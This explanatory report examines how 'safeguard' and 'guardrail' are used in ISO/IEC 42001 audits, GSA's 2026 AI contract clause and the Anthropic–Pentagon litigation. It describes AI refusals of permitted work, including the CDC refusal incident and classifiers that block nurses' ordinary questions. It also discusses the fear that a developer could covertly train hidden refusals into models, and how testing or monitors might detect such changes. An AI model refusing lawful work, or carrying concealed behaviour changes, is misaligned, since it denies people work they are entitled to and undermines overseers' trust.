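| What is it? | A written procedure and a named role | A specification, a table of correct doses and the settings |
| Is it fit for the job? | The nurses' qualifications and training records | Test results for the version now in use |
| Does it operate? | Approvals for a sample of replies | Event logs for a sample of answers |
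| Does it work? | The share of planted errors that nurses caught | The share of wrong doses it missed and of correct ones it blocked |
| What if it is unavailable? | A rule for hours when no nurse is on duty | A setting that holds the answer back if the check cannot run |

To check the process, the auditor would probably start with a sample. If 5% of all replies had gone out without approval, a random sample of 60 would have about a 4.6% chance of containing none of them (0.95^60). Sixty approved replies are therefore fairly good evidence that the nurses rarely skip the step, but poor evidence that they notice wrong doses, since a tired nurse can approve a reply without checking the number. Annex B mentions a better test, the "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data". The firm could put wrong doses in the queue, with nothing going out to patients, and count how many the nurses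 catch.

If the safeguard is a classifier, the logs can show whether it ran on each answer, and the main question becomes how often it is wrong. Annex B gives the F1 score as an example of a suitable measure. For a dose checker, let *TP* be the wrong doses it flags, *FN* the wrong doses it misses and *FP* the correct answers it flags by mistake. Then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

On a test set with 50 wrong doses, a classifier that flagged 45, missed 5 and blocked 15 correct answers would have an F1 score of 90/110, or 0.82. One that flagged 36, missed 14 and blocked only 2 correct answers would score 72/88, also 0.82, but would let through nearly three times as many dangerous answers. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves both the measure and the target to the organisation. An auditor can check that the organisation set a target, had reasons for it and met it, but the standard doesn't specify how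 many wrong doses may go undetected.

The two readings also lead the auditor to different organisations. The nurses work for the clinic, which holds the approvals and training records. The software firm can show these only if the clinic, its customer, cooperates. The firm or its cloud host holds the classifier's logs. If the host runs the classifier, clause 8.1 still requires the firm to ensure that this outside service is "controlled", though the firm may not be able to see how the classifier works.

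A careful auditor wouldn't accept "safeguard in place" in the plan, because the standard requires the firm to document the necessary controls and the phrase doesn't identify one. The firm would have to write down whether it meant the nurse, the classifier or both, which is more detail than a product page usually gives. A less careful auditor might accept the clinic's written procedure, and a customer who later saw the certificate might assume that the firm had software to check doses. The certificate would still be accurate, because it covers the firm's management system rather than any particular component.

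The choice of reading would matter again after an accident. Suppose the parent receives the dangerous dose and the auditor returns to check for a nonconformity, the standard's term for a requirement that an organisation has not fulfilled. If the plan was for a nurse to approve every reply and this one went out unapproved, the firm has a nonconformity and must find the cause and consider how to prevent a repeat. But suppose the plan relied on a classifier, and managers had accepted that it would miss up to 10% of wrong doses. If the classifier was performing within that limit, the same reply may fall within the remaining risk they approved, and the auditor might record no nonconformity.

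## Buying AI: the US government's draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other US agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001. The draft required "safeguards" for government data and a warning when a change weakened an AI system's "safety guardrails". GSA revised the draft in June, and a final version took effect on October 19. Comments from companies, lawyers and civil-society groups during this process show which words they found unclear and which duties they didn't want.

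### "Basic safeguarding" before AI

The March draft adapts its title from an older clause, FAR 52.204-21, "Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems". That clause was added in 2016 to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing. It defines safeguarding as "measures or controls that are prescribed to protect information systems". It covers systems that a contractor owns or operates and that hold federal contract information, which is unpublished information the contractor receives from the government or produces for it.

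"Basic" means 15 minimum requirements. Contractors must limit access to authorised users, escort visitors, wipe or destroy old disks, correct flaws promptly and keep their protection against malicious code up to date. None of the 15 concerns the quality of a system's output, so a payroll program could get every salary wrong and still meet them all.

A contracts lawyer who knew the FAR clause would therefore expect "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to cover access controls and data breaches, and part of the March draft did.

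### The March draft

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses "safeguards" in its older sense. Paragraph (d) requires "reasonable technical, administrative, physical, and organizational safeguards" against the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of government data. The first three adjectives also describe the safeguards required by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

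Beyond data security, the draft required American AI systems, gave the government ownership of all outputs, and obliged vendors to keep their systems free of "ideological dogmas". It also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the "any lawful use" terms the Defense Department had demanded from Anthropic.

Under that licence, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this does not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights.

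That addition made it legally important which layer of a system enforced the vendor's policy. Suppose two vendors both forbid the use of their models for tracking individuals. One enforces the ban with a runtime classifier that it can switch off for government users, and the draft seems to require it to do so. The other has trained its model to decline such requests, and the draft doesn't require it to retrain the model. A strict contracting officer, the official who signs and manages a contract for the government, might object that the second system still refuses and that the vendor must find another remedy, such as a system prompt that permits the request. The draft doesn't settle whether the officer would be right.

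Lawyers used several of this report's words to describe what the bar on refusals would remove. Hayes, Shirley and Timm (2026), of the law firm Burr & Forman, took it to cover content moderation and model guardrails. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that it could override "embedded safety and ethical guardrails designed by AI developers". If "embedded" means trained into the weights, the sentence about retraining would have protected at least some of those guardrails.

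The word "guardrails" appears in paragraph (h), which covers changes to the service. The contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any new limitations.

The draft defines twelve terms, including "Custom Development" and "Service Provider", but not "guardrail", "behavioral constraint" or "discretionary policy". GSA does keep its two main terms distinct, using "safeguards" for measures that protect the government's data and "guardrails" for measures that restrain the AI system, but it is unclear which measures count as guardrails.

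The wording of the notice duty was also ambiguous. The sentence covers any change that "materially increases output bias" or that weakens guardrails or constraints "impacting lawful usage". The word "materially" may apply only to bias, in which case a contractor would have to report even a trivial loosening of a guardrail. The phrase "impacting lawful usage" may limit the duty to guardrails that hinder lawful work. On that reading, a contractor would have to tell the government about weakening a guardrail that hindered the government's own work, but perhaps not about weakening one that protected against crime.

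One of the draft's data safeguards could also weaken abuse monitoring. The draft required "eyes off" procedures, which let people at the vendor look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Providers often rely on human reviewers to investigate suspected abuse, and it was unclear whether such reviews would count as strictly necessary. The June version kept a similar restriction, and the trade group that commented on it most fully asked GSA to clarify whether vendors' staff could still review data for "safety, abuse moderation, or quality assurance".

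### Who must report a weaker guardrail

Suppose the clinic with the chatbot belongs to the federal government and bought the service through GSA. The software firm signed the contract, so it is the "Contractor". The AI company that trained and hosts the model is a "Service Provider", the draft's term for a company that provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract.

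In the first case, the developer runs a classifier that blocks answers about lethal amounts of medicine. It finds that the classifier also blocks answers to many of the nurses' ordinary questions, so it raises the threshold to let more answers through. The developer knows the date of the change, the old and new settings and probably the test results. The software firm knows only what the developer announces, unless it notices that the chatbot now answers questions it didn't answer before.

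In the second case, the developer retrains the model and the new version declines fewer dangerous requests. No separate component has changed, and there is no setting to compare. Even the developer may not know that refusals have dropped, if it was trying to improve something else and didn't test refusals on medical questions.

The software firm could look for the change by sending both versions a set of harmful requests, but a small test could easily miss it. If the old version refuses 90% of such requests and the new one 80%, a test of 50 requests per version would have about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance, the firm would need about 200 requests per version. It would also have to run the test while the old version was still available.

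An engineer who uses "guardrail" only for runtime classifiers would report the first change but might think the word didn't cover the second. The other half of GSA's phrase does cover it, because a trained refusal is plainly a behavioural constraint. The definition of "guardrail" therefore affects the duty to report mainly for measures that are neither classifiers nor part of the model's behaviour.

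| Change | If "guardrail" means a runtime classifier | If it means any protective measure | How the software firm might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm loosens its own classifier | Report | Report | It made the change |
| The developer loosens a classifier on its servers | Report | Report | Release notes, or different results |
| A retrained model refuses less | Report as a "behavioral constraint" | Report | A new version number, or its own tests |
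| The developer drops a ban from its usage policy | Probably no report | Arguable | The new terms |
| The developer's staff stop reviewing flagged chats | Probably no report | Report | Perhaps never |

The larger gap is that the developer, which knows about the looser classifier, doesn't have to tell the government. The March draft places the seven-day notice duty on the Contractor alone, although the neighbouring duties to announce certain planned changes and new suppliers fall on "the Contractor and Service Provider". The software firm, as Contractor, must give notice only within seven days of "identifying" the change, and it may never identify it. Another paragraph makes the firm responsible for the developer's adherence to the clause, but the clause doesn't require the developer to report this change, so the developer's silence isn't a breach.

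Even a perfect definition of "guardrail" would leave this gap open. The firm could close it with a contract requiring the developer to announce such changes, if the developer agreed.

"Decreases" is also ambiguous, because a contractor could describe a change like Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology blocks as either a weaker guardrail or a more accurate one. Reporting the change would be safer, since the contractor could explain its purpose and trade-offs in the required notice, but would need the developer's evaluation to do so.

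### The June revision

GSA had planned to add the clause in the spring to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts open to many agencies. According to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), GSA postponed this and extended the comment period to April 3. On June 17, it published a revised draft for comment in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

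The new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", names data as the thing to protect, which brings "safeguarding" closer to its meaning in the FAR. The clause remained broader than its title. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes requirements for data protection, intellectual property and "ethical artificial intelligence (AI) development".

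GSA's updated clause dropped the bar on refusals, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It kept the guardrail notice but made the grammar clearer. GSA separated the three kinds of change with semicolons, which made a decrease in "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" a separate item, and deleted "impacting lawful usage". A reader could still take "materially" to apply only to bias.

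The June draft replaced the single Service Provider role with four roles: LLM Developer, System Operator, System Integrator and Service Provider. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including protection for the contractor's existing data and a cap on what a contractor might owe for decommissioning a system.

Each role had its own supplementary clause, which the main contractor had to pass down to the companies filling that role. Lawyers call this a flowdown. In principle, a flowdown could close the gap in the clinic's case by binding the developer directly. It also made the word "Contractor" harder to follow, because in each supplementary clause it meant the supplier that received the clause. If GSA included the guardrail notice in the developer's clause, "the Contractor must notify" would require the company that trained the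 model to give notice.

The main contractor still carried much of the risk. As Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, it remained responsible for compliance by third parties. It had to show due diligence in choosing and overseeing its suppliers, either by passing the clause down to them or by getting each one to sign a statement that it had met the requirements.

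### What the commenters wanted

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, submitted one of the most detailed, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It quoted the guardrail sentence in full and objected that a main contractor often can't know when someone else's model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. The association asked GSA to limit the duty to changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover.

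For the guardrail notice, this request may have added little to the draft, because the seven days already began only when the contractor identified the change. The complaint was stronger against another paragraph, which required 30 days' notice before any planned material change to the model, because a software firm can't give that notice if it learns about the change on the day it happens.

Others made the same point about control. BSA, which represents software companies, wrote that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to the developers of large language models. A small firm that buys access on a developer's standard terms has little power to change them. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope, a phased start and relief for developers of open-weight models, who may not know who is using their work.

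The largest companies had different main concerns. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", the rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement did complain about one undefined safety term, "incident". The draft required a report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, as the Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines it. That definition covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, and violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The software firm would have to report the theft of the clinic's chat logs, but if the chatbot told a parent a dangerous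 dose, the firm would have to report it only if someone had also broken a law or one of those policies. The coalition wanted a separate category for AI-specific incidents, with its own reporting criteria.

Civil-society groups worried more about what the government would do with the systems than about contractors' obligations. In joint comments with CDT and others on the March draft, the digital rights organisation EFF (2026) called the licence for all lawful purposes unclear and warned that it could conflict with "alignment training that restricts harmful outputs". The groups also referred to "our legal system's existing guardrails", meaning limits on the government. The comments on this one clause thus used "guardrails" for constraints on both a model and the state buying it.

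### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. GSA (2026) explained in an April memo that such deviations may add language that an executive order or a White House memorandum requires. A deviation is quicker than formal rulemaking and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

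Contracting officers could use the clause at once and may also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update scheduled for November 6. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause as a deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. So at the start of December 2026, the clause is binding contract policy, but GSA could still change it after another round of public comment.

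GSA kept the seven-day notice. According to Will, it now applies to a "material change" that increases bias, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The word "material" now qualifies all three, so a contractor need not report a trivial loosening. GSA had thus revised the sentence twice. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley's summary of the final text, does not list "guardrail" among the notable changes to the definitions.

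GSA replaced the definitions of the four roles with one for "Subcontractor", a company that supplies goods or services for the contract and handles government data. Nvidia had argued in its comments that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

The change matters for the clinic. If the developer hosts the model, it receives the parents' questions and is probably a subcontractor to which the software firm must pass on the clause. If the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the data and has no duties under the contract. But the firm then decides when to install a new version, so the developer can't change the model without the firm knowing. The firm would still have to test whether the new version refused less often.

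The final clause also eased other requirements. Contractors must report "material" violations within 72 hours, whereas the June draft covered any known failure to comply. They must use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and the cost of decommissioning a system can't exceed 25% of the order. The clause drops most of the rules on political neutrality, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

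*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, who welcomed the removal of most of the neutrality language as proof of how unworkable it had been. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and feared that it could become a pretext for rejecting vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the shorter clause would do much less harm but still left officials some room to pressure vendors politically.

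### Other purchasing rules

GSA's clause carries out policies set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI and requires measures such as testing before launch, an impact assessment and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to write contract terms on data, intellectual property, monitoring and vendor lock-in. It also calls for vendors to notify agencies before they add new AI features. By contrast, the guardrail notice in GSA's clause may arrive up to a week after a contractor identifies a change.

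A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the neutrality and truthfulness of large language models. It requires agencies to ask vendors for documents including an acceptable-use policy and a model or system card. The March draft of the contract clause would have taken priority over any such policy and barred the system from refusing work because of it. The vendor then could not have enforced its policy against the agency that had asked for it.

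The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement used the memoranda to criticize GSA. It quoted M-25-22's instruction that the government "must communicate clear and specific requirements" to vendors. It also pointed out that the June draft required help with an "LLM Impact Assessment", while M-25-21 defines only an "AI Impact Assessment".

The European Union has voluntary model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a group of procurement experts updated in March 2025. A full version covers high-risk systems and a lighter one covers others, both based on the terms of the AI Act. The supplier's duties include managing risks, supplying documentation and making human oversight possible.

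Buyers and suppliers who use the full version also complete annexes that describe the system's intended purpose and the measures for oversight, accuracy and security. For the clinic, an annex could name the nurse's approval, the dose checker and the share of wrong doses that the checker may miss. If one of these measures later changed, the parties could compare it with the annex without having to decide whether it had been a guardrail. GSA's March draft also let an agency and a contractor agree to revise the paragraphs on refusals and change notices for a particular order, so an agency could have listed the guardrails it cared about.

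### Unclear words or unwelcome duties

Most industry objections were to duties that companies understood well enough. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made 26 numbered comments on the June draft, and in at least nine it complained that a term was undefined, ambiguous, vague or subjective. These terms included "processed by", "incidental", "incident" and "failure to remediate". The other comments were mainly about ownership, cost and control.

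The complaints about wording were often about money too. The association wanted "processed by a LLM" defined narrowly because that phrase determined which contracts would carry the whole clause. The definition of "guardrails" mattered less, because a contractor that reads the word broadly sends only a few more notices, and the phrase "behavioral constraints" already covers much of what a narrow reading would leave out.

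The bar on refusals mattered much more, and removing it is the largest change between the drafts that affects an AI system's safety measures. Among the opponents, EFF and its partners found "lawful purposes" too open-ended and also thought vendors should be able to keep safety measures that the licence might override. A more precise definition of the purposes would have answered only the first objection.

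One undefined phrase did lead to a change in the text. Both drafts let contractors treat technical records, such as token counts and processing times, as their own only if the records contained no "government usage context". The meaning and limits of that phrase were unclear. A log of traffic volumes contains no government documents, but a sudden rise in one agency's traffic at night might reveal an operation. At GSA's July listening session, Tillipman proposed a test based on whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record did. The final clause contains a definition with nearly the same elements.

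That episode comes closer than the guardrail notice to a case where a word's meaning mattered. The phrase could be read narrowly or broadly, and the two readings gave contractors different rights over their logs. GSA settled the question in the text after someone had shown it how. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to many other terms but did not ask GSA to define "guardrail".

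## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute: three meanings of guardrail in court

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain as a risk to national security. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Because the department had relied on two similar statutes, Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. By the end of September, Anthropic had won one case and lost the other.

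In the court papers, "guardrail" can mean a clause in a contract or a behaviour trained into a model, and a reader could also take it to mean software that monitors a model while it runs. Unlike a contract clause, a trained refusal can stop the model from doing a task. Much of the argument in court was about whether Anthropic's open insistence on the clause was a reason to fear a hidden refusal trained into the model.

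### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

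Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. By January 2026 it permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions were in force when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

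In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. A more reliable model might one day meet that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic's main worry was that AI changes what a government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law would not have resolved that worry, because Anthropic thought the law had gaps.

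The department held that elected leaders and their officials decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier doesn't get a say. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised those concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

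Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### From a contract term to a security risk

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, though the government later conceded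 that this order had no statutory basis.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. One rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a defence procurement law, and the other on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws let the Secretary exclude a supplier when doing so is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) identifies the companies Congress had in mind when it passed the 2018 act: Kaspersky, a Russian software firm with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

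The reasons for the designations come mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. According to Michael, the risk began as a manageable "technical and business negotiation", rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when the company supposedly asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He wrote that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" made it worse. Finally, he said, the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

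The parties give different accounts of the conversations behind two of these points. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role and points out that it offered contract language giving up any operational veto. As for the military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company did not object to that use.

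Michael also moved between contractual and technical restrictions. He wrote that "by embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. "Embedding" can mean writing terms into a contract or building behaviour into software, and the rest of the memorandum is about software. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

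On March 4, after the designations were complete, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". The two courts later gave very different weight to such signs that the department still wanted a deal.

### What each side called a guardrail

Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, gave separate names to three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training or "alignment", "safeguards" that detect harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy. The parties named these layers less consistently.

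| Layer | How the word appears in the dispute | What Anthropic can do after the department deploys a model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | "Safety guardrails" that supposedly give Anthropic a veto | Object under the contract; it can't see the department's prompts or enforce the policy technically |
| Trained behaviour | The "different safety guardrails" of Claude Gov; guardrails that the government fears in future versions | Nothing to the deployed model; it can train the next one differently |
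| Runtime classifiers | Usually "safeguards", "classifiers" or "monitoring systems" | Nothing; it can neither operate nor access them |

Anthropic's brief uses "guardrail" in both of the first two senses. Its introduction summarises the government's theory as the claim that Anthropic's "safety guardrails" give the company an operational veto. There, the phrase can only mean the two contractual limits. Eleven pages later, the brief explains that Claude Gov has "different safety guardrails" from the standard models because Anthropic trained it to work with classified material, which a standard model may refuse to do. A judge who read the introduction with the second meaning in mind would conclude that Anthropic had built the two contractual limits into the software.

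In a January essay, Amodei had called for "guardrails" against AI-enabled totalitarianism. He was using the word in another sense, the policy one, to mean limits on governments.

The court case dealt most clearly with the runtime layer. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic told the appeals court that after deployment it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". Anthropic also has no remote switch. A deployed model stays as it is until the department replaces it with a new one that the department and the cloud providers have tested. The government produced no evidence against any of this in the California case.

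The government mostly used "guardrail" to mean something trained into the model. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", a phrase that leaves open whether the guardrails are part of the weights or separate from them. James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, was clearer at a hearing in California on July 30. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the hearing, Parloff (2026) paraphrased Harlow as saying that Anthropic could develop new policy positions and bake them into its models as guardrails, which it might not disclose. With every update, the department would have to ask whether there had "been a new guardrail slipped into this model".

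By then the government had changed its argument. In his first declaration, on March 17, Michael had said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. In the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to deployed models was not the department's true concern. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called the change strong evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. But officials who had misunderstood the technology, learned better and still distrusted the supplier would probably have changed their argument too.

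### A refusal at the CDC

The government had one real example of a guardrail interfering with an agency's work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Harlow told Lin that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from doing something it was permitted to do. The department feared the same thing would happen when soldiers' or civilians' lives were at risk.

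Lin replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which came with restrictions. She added in her order that Anthropic had worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it, and that nothing in the record suggested the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or even careless.

How much the example proves depends on which layer refused the prompts, and the order doesn't identify it. If one of the commercial product's classifiers blocked them, the incident has little bearing on Claude Gov, which has no such classifier. But if the refusals came from training, Harlow had a better point. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it would still be there on a classified network, where Anthropic couldn't remove it. The department would have to find it by testing before deployment.

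Testing can find some kinds of refusal much more easily than others. If a new version wrongly refused one lawful task in a thousand, at random, a tester who tried a thousand tasks would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one refusal (1 − 0.999^1000), and would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance. A refusal tied to one subject is easier to find, if the testers think to ask about that subject. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's evidence that the department tests each model on the scenarios it plans to use it for, and the government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate. Harlow answered more generally that nobody can take a frontier AI model apart to check that it meets the specification, as one can with a rifle.

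### The California rulings

In her first ruling, on March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction temporarily blocking the section 3252 designation and the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that she found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

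Lin's final judgment on August 27 mostly favored Anthropic. Section 3252 addresses the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise undermine it. Lin held that these words concern "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic's lawyers had similarly argued that a real saboteur would have signed the department's contract and kept quiet.

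Lin also reasoned that the risk from updates did not set Anthropic apart, because many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into their next product. That left only the company's questions and its public criticism, and she refused to treat either as a sign of an adversary.

The layers mattered in one part of Lin's ruling. Except in an emergency, the Constitution's due process clause usually requires the government to let a company respond before taking away something like the right to compete for federal work. Lin found no emergency, and said an early hearing would have been useful because the designation rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". Michael had mainly feared that Anthropic would disable or change Claude during an operation, and the company could have shown immediately that it had no way to do so.

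The judge found procedural faults too. The wrong office had written the risk assessment, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered less intrusive measures. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the threats began only after the dispute became public.

### Retraining and the word "manipulate"

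Congress sent challenges under section 4713 to a different court, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. That court was more receptive to the government from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

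On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the decision as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The two statutes differ in only a few words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
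| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, explains that he and Rao read the section to mean that anyone can "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny its use, even with a good motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

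Anthropic had answered that it couldn't do anything to a deployed model. The majority instead considered the models Anthropic would supply over time. The judges did not expect the department to make do with old systems "trapped in amber", and every new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape Claude's behavior through training.

The majority's reasoning connects the contract with the model's weights. In the majority's view, Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" showed that it didn't want Claude to do some lawful military tasks, and retraining gave the company a way to act on that preference. On this reasoning, the usage policy could be a security concern even if it didn't enforce itself, because the company that held it would also train the next model.

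A weakness of this reasoning is that it describes a risk without an example of it happening. In the California case, Lin found that the government had no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with the department's operations or planned to. The reading is also very broad, since every developer shapes its models through training. Anthropic stood out because it had announced a disagreement, but a developer that kept its disagreement private could shape its models in the same way with less chance of attracting attention.

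The statute supports the majority because it is about risk, so the department didn't have to wait for an incident. A buyer may also reasonably worry more about a supplier that has named two lawful uses it opposes than about one that has named none. The majority held that Hegseth was entitled to prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic had suggested narrower measures, such as limiting the ban to systems that might plausibly involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

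Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" both describe hostile acts, and in her view they limit "manipulate", the more general word that ends the section's list, to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. The section would then not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

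Dictionaries don't settle what "manipulate" means here. Anthropic quoted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which has a sense of the word that means to control something in a "subtle, devious, or underhand manner". But people also manipulate a lever or a spreadsheet without deceiving anyone. Each camp had a reason in the statute for its reading. The neighbouring verbs supported Henderson's, and the phrase "any person", where the older law has "an adversary", supported the majority's.

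The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the two courts could both be right about what the statutes mean. They disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin found that the government had made an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

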